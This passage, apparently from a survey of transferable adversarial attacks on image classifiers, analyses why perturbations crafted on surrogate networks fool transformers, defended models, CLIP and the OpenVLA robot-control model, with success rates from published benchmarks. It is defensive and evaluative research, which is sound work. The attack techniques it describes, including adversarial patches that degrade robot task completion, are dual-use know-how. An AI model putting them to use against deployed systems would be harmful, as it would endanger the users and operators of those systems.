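The features available to the attack depend on the surrogate's training. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared ResNet-50s that had been adversarially trained against perturbations of different $\ell_2$ sizes. They ran 300-step targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 16/255 per pixel, combining momentum with random transformations and gradient smoothing. Success meant that the victim gave the chosen wrong label. CLIP, one of the victims, is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

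| Perturbation size in the surrogate's training | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0 | 43.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

A perturbation of length 0.1 is tiny compared with a sign perturbation at the usual limit, which has a length of about 24. Training the surrogate against such small perturbations made the attack on ViT more than eight times as successful. A training length of about 0.1 worked best against convolutional victims, while attacks on transformers worked best with a more robust surrogate. Success against both fell when the surrogate was made even more robust.

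To investigate the cause, Springer and colleagues altered one photograph until the surrogate's last layer before the classifier responded to it as it did to another photograph. They then measured the cosine similarity between the responses of a victim's last internal layer to the two images. With an ordinary surrogate, the average was 0.333 for VGG-16 and 0.066 for ViT. With training size 0.1, these rose to 0.528 and 0.195, but with size 5 they were 0.333 and 0.086.

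Springer and colleagues infer that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of many other networks, while ordinary networks share only a few highly vulnerable features. Very robust networks seem to ignore many of the fragile features that ordinary victims use. The cosines support this account for a fixed victim, but they can't be compared between victims. For CLIP, the cosine was already 0.529 with the ordinary surrogate, though the targeted attack from that surrogate almost never worked.

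All the surrogates in this study were ResNet-50s, so the large gains on transformers came from training alone. Shared training images cannot explain the whole effect, because CLIP learned from captions instead of ImageNet labels. A smoother loss is another likely cause, for the reasons given earlier for gradient alignment.

### Robust surrogates across many architectures

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, extended the comparison to other architectures. Its authors adversarially trained 36 models against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For the main transfer test, they used four small surrogates and eight larger victims, each with ordinary and adversarial training. They made the perturbations with a momentum attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, at $\epsilon=16/255$. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on 2,000 images, in per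 cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

| | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary surrogates | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6 | 13.2 |

The study presents the 13.2 per cent as evidence that adversarially trained networks share a particular weakness. Part of the difference from the 26.6 per cent arises because the robust victims were less accurate before the attack. Robust surrogates reduced accuracy by 51 to 52 points on both kinds of victim. The robust victims still lost a larger share of their original accuracy, keeping about a fifth of it while the ordinary ones kept about a third. The contrast between surrogates is much clearer on robust victims, where ordinary surrogates reduced accuracy by only 16 points.

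On ordinary victims, the robust surrogate was better in 27 of the 32 pairs. The exceptions bear on the role of architecture. In three of them, surrogate and victim belonged to the same family:

| Surrogate and victim | Accuracy, ordinary surrogate | Accuracy, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, DenseNet-201 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, EfficientNet-B7 | 14.4 | 22.9 |
| ViT-Tiny, ViT-Base | 33.9 | 39.5 |

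In the other two exceptions, the gap was under 1.5 points. Networks of the same family may share fragile features that adversarial training removes from the surrogate. Its attacks would then transfer less well within its own family but better to most others. The pattern also appears in the vision transformers, so it supports an effect of architecture in general, not of convolution in particular.

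### Fitting the gradient to the data

The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) retrains the surrogate with a different aim. Every natural image of a class comes from some distribution $p(x\mid y)$, which is high for typical images of class $y$ and low for images that do not look like the class. Wang and colleagues explain that DRA fine-tunes the surrogate on its classification loss and on the distance between two gradients:

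$$
\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y).
$$

The first gradient is the surrogate's own, and the second points towards more typical images of the class. After successful fine-tuning, an attack that lowers the surrogate's confidence also moves the image towards regions where images of that class are rare. Suppose that brightness alone describes a class and follows a bell curve with mean 5 and variance 1. For an image of brightness 6, the second gradient is −1, which points back towards the mean. The attack moves the opposite way and makes the image brighter.

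Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, but the fine-tuning does not need it. If $s(x)$ is the surrogate's gradient, a standard identity from statistics, obtained by integration by parts, gives

$$
\mathbb E\,\big\|s(x)-\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)\big\|_2^2
=\mathbb E\big[\|s(x)\|_2^2+2\,\nabla\!\cdot s(x)\big]+\text{constant},
$$

where the average is over images of class $y$ and $\nabla\cdot s$ is the sum of the derivatives of each component of $s$ with respect to its own pixel. The right-hand side requires only sample images and the surrogate. Its first term penalises long input gradients, as did one of the training methods that made CIFAR-10 surrogates transfer better. Part of DRA's success may therefore come from a smoother surrogate, not from a better match with the data.

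### Gains on convolutional networks and transformers

These are the benchmark's success rates, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last two columns are averages over the same three convolutional victims and three transformers as before.

| Attack | What it changes | VGG-16 | ViT | Convolutional | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | nothing | 57.9 | 14.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
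| SGM | gradient through residual blocks | 73.2 | 18.9 | 64.9 | 31.4 |
| LinBP | gradient through ReLU | 87.7 | 18.9 | 72.1 | 26.3 |
| BPA | gradient through ReLU and max pooling | 96.9 | 41.4 | 92.1 | 52.3 |
| DRA | the surrogate's weights | 96.8 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 79.8 |

The early gradient methods helped mostly against convolutional networks. LinBP gained 29.8 points against VGG-16 and 4.4 against ViT, while SGM gained 15.3 and 4.4. BPA and DRA were equally successful against VGG-16, but DRA was far more successful against ViT.

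Success on VGG-16 cannot rise much above 97 per cent, so gains in percentage points are hard to compare. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) allow for this ceiling. Compared with MI-FGSM, LinBP multiplied the odds by 5.2 on VGG-16 and 1.4 on ViT, BPA by about 23 and 4, and DRA by about 22 and 18. By this measure too, DRA was the only one of the four to improve the attack by a similar factor on both networks.

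One explanation is that SGM, LinBP and BPA keep the surrogate's learned features and only change how much each contributes to the gradient. If a transformer does not use those features, attacking them will not fool it, however they are weighted. DRA changes the features but keeps the ResNet-50 architecture, so the low success of plain attacks on ViT is not an inevitable result of using a convolutional surrogate.

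An attack called IAA is also designed to align the surrogate's gradient with the data distribution, but it leaves the learned weights unchanged. It replaces ReLU with a smooth function, scales the residual branches and searches for the best settings for both. Its success rates were 81.7 per cent on VGG-16 and 19.5 per cent on ViT, much closer to LinBP's than to DRA's.

Retraining does not always help against transformers, however. Model alignment, which fine-tunes the surrogate to agree with another trained network, reached 95.8 per cent on VGG-16 but 38.4 per cent on ViT. The dark surrogate model, which learns from another network's predictions on blended images, reached 96.5 and 28.4 per cent. The benefit evidently depends on what the surrogate learns in retraining. DRA also uses more resources than SGM, since it needs training images and extra computation, while SGM works on any suitable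 network without retraining. An attacker can also combine the approaches, because a retrained surrogate still has residual connections and ReLUs.

### A proposed common mechanism

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* that the twelve methods all work by reducing the interaction between different regions of a perturbation. The methods include SGM, LinBP, ILA, FIA, momentum and adversarially trained surrogates.

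Two regions interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that region $a$ alone raises the surrogate's loss by 0.2, region $b$ alone raises it by 0.3, and both together raise it by 0.9. Their interaction is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4. When there are more regions, the definition averages this quantity over different sets $S$ of other regions that are also present:

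$$
I_{ab}=\mathbb E_S\big[\Delta_S(a,b)-\Delta_S(a)-\Delta_S(b)\big],
$$

where $\Delta_S$ is the further rise in loss from adding the regions in brackets to those in $S$. A perturbation with strong interactions works only if many regions act together in just the right way, and another network may not respond to the same combination.

Zhang and colleagues first prove that attacks with many steps produce stronger interactions than single-step attacks. In earlier experiments, many-step perturbations had transferred worse, which suggested that strong interactions are associated with poor transfer. To explain why, they assume that networks recognise a given class in partly similar ways but often differ on the second most likely class. The link to transfer depends on these two assumptions as well as on the definition of interaction.

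The proofs also simplify the attacks considerably. They approximate the loss by its slope and curvature at the original image, and they omit the sign function and the step that keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$. Under this approximation, the total interaction is

$$
\sum_{a,b}I_{ab}=\delta^{\top}H\delta,
$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss and the sum includes each region's interaction with itself. This is the curvature of the surrogate's loss along the perturbation, multiplied by the perturbation's squared length. The interaction account is therefore closely related to the smoothness account, and evidence for one is partly evidence for the other.

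Another assumption is that the perturbation hardly changes which ReLUs are on. This fits poorly with LinBP, whose rationale is largely that a perturbation can switch units on. If each ReLU stays on or off, the surrogate's logits are linear functions of the pixels, and all the curvature comes from the final softmax. The twelve methods are also not equally well supported. The proof for LinBP covers only two-class problems, and the case for SGM rests on an analogy with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

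Zhang and colleagues tested the correlation on 50 ImageNet photographs, transferring perturbations from ResNets to DenseNets and vice versa. They varied the settings of a single attack and found that perturbations with weaker interactions transferred better. But the test used only convolutional networks and did not compare the twelve methods with one another.

Stronger evidence comes from an attack that penalises interactions directly. On 1,000 images, with $\epsilon=16/255$ and ResNet-34 as the surrogate, adding the penalty raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from 27.4 to 56.9 per cent for PGD and from 63.9 to 68.9 per cent for SGM. Reducing interactions can therefore improve transfer. The gain was much smaller with SGM, as expected from the theory if SGM also reduces interactions.

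The interaction penalty helped less in the benchmark, where an attack combining it with momentum fooled VGG-16 59.4 per cent of the time and ViT 14.8 per cent, almost the same as MI-FGSM alone. The benchmark used ten steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 100 and counted the most transferable perturbation from each attack. Long attacks without momentum overfit the surrogate most, so they probably benefit most from the penalty.

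If momentum already removes most of the harmful interactions, something else must explain the remaining differences between attacks. With the same optimiser, LinBP raised success on VGG-16 by almost 30 points more than the interaction penalty did. The interaction account also relies only on interactions within the surrogate, so it cannot by itself predict that LinBP will help greatly against VGG-16 but hardly at all against ViT.

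## Transformers, defended models and deployed systems as victims

Plain attacks built on a convolutional network transfer best to other convolutional networks with ordinary training. Transformers, defended models and deployed systems each depart from those conditions, so testing attacks on them helps show how much of the advantage comes from convolution.

### Several convolutional surrogates at once

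The simplest ensemble attack averages the predicted probabilities of several networks and follows the gradient of the resulting loss. Averaging shrinks the gradient along directions that affect only one network, but not along directions that affect them all.

Wang and colleagues combined the four convolutional networks in their benchmark in this way. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Surrogates | ViT | PiT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
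|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 14.5 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
| Four convolutional networks | 32.2 | 52.6 | 65.3 | 43.4 | 20.6 |

The ensemble more than doubled the success rate on every transformer, but ViT still labelled about two-thirds of the images correctly. The benchmark does not measure how much an ensemble helps against convolutional victims, because all four of its convolutional networks are surrogates here.

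A toy calculation suggests why averaging more surrogates from the same family might bring limited gains. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of three perpendicular patterns of equal strength: one shared by all image models, one shared by the network's family, and one unique to that network. One convolutional surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.33 with a target transformer's. Averaging the gradients of four convolutional surrogates raises this to 0.38, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.41, because the convolutional family's pattern never averages out. Averaging one convolutional network with one transformer other than the target gives 0.61.

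The toy model's assumption that the patterns always have the same strength in a network's gradient is too rigid. OPS, the attack that averages over many transformed and noisy copies, fooled ViT 90.6 per cent of the time using only ResNet-50. A convolutional network therefore contains enough information to fool a basic transformer, even though a plain attack on four such networks does not exploit it. MBA, which samples many slightly different versions of a network after fine-tuning, reached 53.7 per cent on ViT and 82.1 per cent on Swin, so varying the weights can evidently help more than adding a few architectures.

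Wang and colleagues' results hardly support their further conclusion that equal averaging is inferior to methods that adjust each surrogate's influence or correct for disagreements between gradients. Four such methods fooled ViT between 23.9 and 33.0 per cent of the time, against 32.2 per cent for equal averaging. Only one of the four had a higher average success rate across all 13 models, by 0.3 percentage points.

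### Searching a generative model's latent space

The *Latent Transfer Attack* takes a different route to transformers. It uses part of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. An encoder compresses a photograph into a smaller array of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. The attack adjusts the code $z$ to minimise

$$
-\mathbb E_T\big[J(T(D(z)),y)\big]+\frac{10}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;|D(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big),
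$$

where $T$ is a random resizing and cropping and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The first term raises the surrogate's loss, and the second penalises changes larger than $\epsilon$. The decoder has learned to produce natural-looking images, so small changes to the code mostly appear as broad, smooth changes in the picture.

The paper argues that many other attacks transfer poorly to transformers because they overfit to the biases of one architecture, either by targeting convolutional features or by following gradients pixel by pixel. Its results fit this pattern. The table compares it with two attacks on a surrogate's internal features, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The convolutional column averages four victims, and the transformer column averages ViT, PiT and Swin:

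| Attack | Convolutional, per cent | Transformers, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 94.5 | 62.5 |
| BFA | 91.6 | 68.3 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 90.9 | 84.6 |

The latent attack did slightly worse than the others on convolutional networks and much better on transformers. But OPS, which changes pixels directly, averaged 94.1 per cent on the same three transformers in the benchmark. The two studies used different photographs, but GI-FGSM, an attack tested in both, performed almost identically in each. An attack that searches pixel by pixel is therefore not necessarily limited to convolutional victims.

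The latent attack also exceeds its nominal limit of 16/255, because the penalty only discourages violations. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, measures how close an altered image is to the original. If no pixel changes by more than 16 steps, the ratio is at least $20\log_{10}(255/16)$, or 24.05 decibels. The attack's images averaged 22.26 decibels with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 18.75 with VGG-16, which correspond to typical changes of about 20 and 29 steps. The VGG-16 version's average success rate of 98.4 per cent is therefore not comparable with the rates of attacks that respect the limit.

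Some of the change comes from encoding and decoding the photograph, which moves pixels by about 13 steps even without an attack. The networks mislabelled 10.2 per cent of these unattacked reconstructions. The attack's average success stayed between 89.5 and 89.9 per cent as $\epsilon$ varied from 4/255 to 32/255, which is further evidence that this limit barely constrains the attack.

Smoothness alone does not explain the good transfer either. The attack blurs the changes to the latent code every ten steps, and a stronger blur reduced average success from 97.8 to 82.3 per cent.

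### Adversarial training and purification

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$
\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}J_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big].
$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximum represents an attack on each training image. Purification methods such as HGD, NRP and DiffPure instead leave the classifier unchanged and clean each image before classification.

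Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, argue that researchers have mostly tested transfer attacks on victims that are too weak. One of their examples is LGV, a strong attack that trains its surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects many versions of it along the way. At $\epsilon=4/255$, its success rate fell from 87.39 per cent against an ordinary network to 2.17 per cent against an adversarially trained one from 2020.

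Those two figures may come from victims with different architectures, but a comparison between two ResNet-50s gives nearly the same result. The surrogate was an ordinary WideResNet-50, a ResNet with more channels:

| Attack | Ordinary victim, 4/255 | Robust victim, 4/255 | Ordinary victim, 16/255 | Robust victim, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8 | 1.5 | 88.8 | 10.5 |
| TIM | 43.6 | 2.3 | 83.5 | 15.6 |
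| LGV | 90.1 | 1.3 | 99.7 | 15.2 |

Djilani and colleagues count only predictions that the perturbation changed, so ordinary errors do not inflate these percentages the way they inflate the benchmark's. TIM was the weakest of the three against the ordinary victim but the best, by a small margin, against the robust one. Its smoothed perturbations may work better against a victim that has learned to ignore fine detail.

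Purification protects well against plain attacks but poorly against the strongest ones. In the benchmark, MI-FGSM succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time against DiffPure, while OPS succeeded 88.9 per cent. OPS did less well against the adversarially trained model, at 60.9 per cent, a figure that includes the model's ordinary errors. The Latent Transfer Attack, using perturbations made on a ResNet-50, reached 63.9 per cent against DiffPure, compared with 35.5 per cent for its best competitor. Its perturbations are broad and follow the image's content, which makes them harder to separate from the image, though their larger size must also help.

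### Convolutional networks and transformers with similar defences

Age and training may explain much of the gap between the two families in the benchmark. Djilani and colleagues tested a better-matched set: ConvNeXt and Swin models in two sizes, which another team had adversarially trained in much the same way. These are the success rates at $\epsilon=16/255$, in per cent, again with the ordinary WideResNet-50 as the surrogate:

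| Attack | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| LGV | 6.1 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 4.8 |

The convolutional models were fooled more often than the matching transformers in every comparison, but the difference was at most about one percentage point, or between 13 and 27 per cent in relative terms. In the benchmark, MI-FGSM fooled ordinary convolutional networks more than twice as often as ordinary transformers.

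Training therefore probably explains much of the gap, but the comparison is imperfect. Much of ConvNeXt's design comes from Swin, so the two may share weaknesses that older convolutional networks lack. Adversarial training may also have removed the features on which the families differ.

Results with different surrogates support the same conclusion. When Djilani and colleagues replaced an ordinary WideResNet-101 surrogate with an adversarially trained one, the GHOST attack's success rate against the robust Swin-L, a transformer, rose from 0.53 to 8.16 per cent. Its success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate, fell from 49.36 to 17.95 per cent. The input gradients of robust victims were also more closely aligned with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different.

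These surrogates were much more robust than the slightly robust ones that help against ordinary victims. An attacker who does not know how the victim was trained therefore has no single best choice of surrogate.

### Larger filters, blurred pooling and mixed ensembles

Changing the architecture gives less consistent protection. Large filters are a natural test because they relax the assumption of locality but keep weight sharing. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied RepLKNet, a convolutional network with filters of up to 31 by 31 pixels. RepLKNet withstood FGSM and PGD attacks better than both a ResNet and a vision transformer. All the models were pretrained on the same large image collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

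RepLKNet also behaved more like a transformer when random patches covering half of the image were blacked out. Both did far better than typical convolutional networks, whose accuracy collapsed. This supports the simpler explanation that covering the regions important to a ResNet-18 with noise hurt transformers so little because they cope better with missing patches in general.

Other studies found less benefit from large filters:

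- *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested 64 combinations of filter sizes and found that larger filters did not generally improve robustness. They began to help noticeably on images of 128 by 128 pixels, but enlarging the images made the networks less robust overall, so the study still recommends 3 by 3 filters.
- In *RobArch* (2023), robustness rose as the filters grew from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, but the number of weights tripled, from 25.6 to 75.9 million. The advantage disappeared in comparisons between models of similar size.

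The evidence on blurred pooling is also indirect. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) describes earlier findings that adversarially robust networks have less aliasing in their downsampling layers, so fewer high-frequency patterns get misrepresented as low-frequency ones. Reduced aliasing could be a cause of robustness or a result of adversarial training. Zhang points out that early convolutional networks had some protection against aliasing because they used average pooling.

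All of these results concern attacks on the network itself, and a network that resists those may not resist transferred perturbations. The clearest measured effect of blurred downsampling on transfer is to help the attacker, as Deng and colleagues found that it made a ResNet-50 a much better surrogate. A useful next test would be to attack large-filter and blurred networks with perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50. If locality causes much of the shared weakness, large filters should lower the success rate even when accuracy and training stay the same.

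Combining different models can weaken a defence. Djilani and colleagues tested an ensemble of a ConvNeXtV2 and a Swin-L, only one of which was adversarially trained. The ensemble ranked second on a public leaderboard for resistance to direct attacks, but at $\epsilon=4/255$, MI-FGSM fooled it 2.03 per cent of the time, compared with 0.56 per cent for a robust Swin-L alone and 1.68 per cent for the robust ResNet-50. This is probably because the member trained without adversarial examples shares weaknesses with the attacker's surrogate, which was trained the same way. An ensemble of two robust models from different families would be a fairer test of architectural variety.

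### CLIP and robot-control models

Attackers of a deployed system often don't know which images it was trained on. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *MF-CLIP*, asked whether a surrogate with very broad training could make up for this. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, which should have covered most of what a victim model can recognize. Without modification, however, CLIP was no better than other surrogates.

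Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to how CLIP represents similar categories. On a set of 37 pet breeds, it separated cats from dogs clearly but placed the breeds within each group close together. An attack on CLIP therefore gets little information about the finer distinctions that a specialised classifier makes. CLIP helped as a surrogate only after fine-tuning moved the categories further apart. It then beat the best competing method by an average of 15 per cent on three ordinary convolutional victims and by almost 10 per cent on adversarially trained models.

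As a victim, CLIP was not immune to convolutional surrogates, as the targeted attacks by Springer and colleagues from robust ResNet-50s showed.

Robot-control models offer a test of transfer between larger systems. OpenVLA, one such model, combines image encoders with a language model and turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Its developers adapted it from a public vision-language model, Prismatic-7B. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, measured how often it completed simulated tasks when a visible patch covered 5 per cent of its view. The ranges cover three versions of the attack:

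| Source of the patch | What the source shares with OpenVLA | Tasks completed, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | | 68.8 |
| Random noise | | 49.0 |
| PaliGemma-3B | neither the language model nor the full image encoder | 48.7 to 49.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | the language model | 43.8 to 44.9 |
| Prismatic-7B | the language model and the image encoder | 33.2 to 41.4 |

The effect weakened as the surrogate's architecture became more distant from the victim's, and patches from PaliGemma did no better than random noise. Sharing only the language model was not enough for strong transfer. The random patch is an essential control because covering part of the view accounts for more than half of the total loss, even for the best attack.

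The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because OpenVLA also started from Prismatic-7B's weights. Transfer between LLaVA and OpenVLA was modest, even though LLaVA's image encoder and DINOv2, one of OpenVLA's two encoders, are both vision transformers. Sharing a particular trained encoder evidently mattered more than sharing a broad architecture family.

### Laboratory success and risk in use

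An attack's success rate at a perturbation limit of 16/255 is weak evidence about the risk to a deployed system. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, reducing the limit from 16/255 to 4/255 lowered MI-FGSM's success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 from 88.8 to 57.8 per cent, and that of a universal pattern from 70.8 to 8.9 per cent.

People can often see perturbations at the larger limit. In a small study for the Latent Transfer Attack, eight participants viewed images one at a time and classified each as original or modified. They judged 91.5 per cent of the untouched photographs to be original, but only 19.2 per cent of GI-FGSM's images and 19.0 per cent of the latent attack's. "Imperceptible" is not an accurate description of most attacks at this limit, although an attack image could still fool a system if nobody inspects it.

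A deployed system may also resize, crop or compress an image before classifying it. JPEG compression discards fine detail first, so it probably weakens high-frequency perturbations most. Djilani and colleagues cite a finding that attacks were seven times less effective when the attacker ignored the victim's preprocessing. Those attacks relied on queries instead of transfer, and versions that accounted for the preprocessing easily overcame the problem.

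Whether an attack transfers also depends on the victim's labels. A service that labels every breed "dog" would give the same answer if an attack changed only the apparent breed. An attacker who doesn't know the labels cannot tell which changes will alter the service's answer.

Many harmful uses would require a targeted attack, and these succeed much less often. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested several attacks both ways, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. L2T, which learns a new combination of image transformations at each step, had the best results among the targeted attacks on most undefended victims. In each cell below, the first figure is the rate for any wrong label and the second is the rate for the chosen label, in per cent:

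| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 96.8 / 27.2 | 54.3 / 4.4 | 84.7 / 29.2 | 44.8 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 0.1 |
| DeCoWA | 98.7 / 20.7 | 59.8 / 7.2 | 75.6 / 31.5 | 50.5 / 0.1 | 41.3 / 0.1 |
| L2T | 95.1 / 80.5 | 63.2 / 41.5 | 86.4 / 84.3 | 48.6 / 0.2 | 42.1 / 2.9 |

A good targeted attack still worked against undefended models, and L2T did slightly better on Swin than on the convolutional VGG-16. Against the adversarially trained model, none of the three attacks produced the chosen label for more than 0.2 per cent of images. Ordinary errors seldom match a label chosen in advance, so they inflate these targeted rates much less than the untargeted ones.

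OPS appears to be an exception, with a targeted rate of 45.2 per cent on the adversarially trained model, but that figure may count any wrong label. Its targeted rate on the undefended VGG-16 was only 19.7 per cent, and a defended model should not be easier to steer towards a chosen label.
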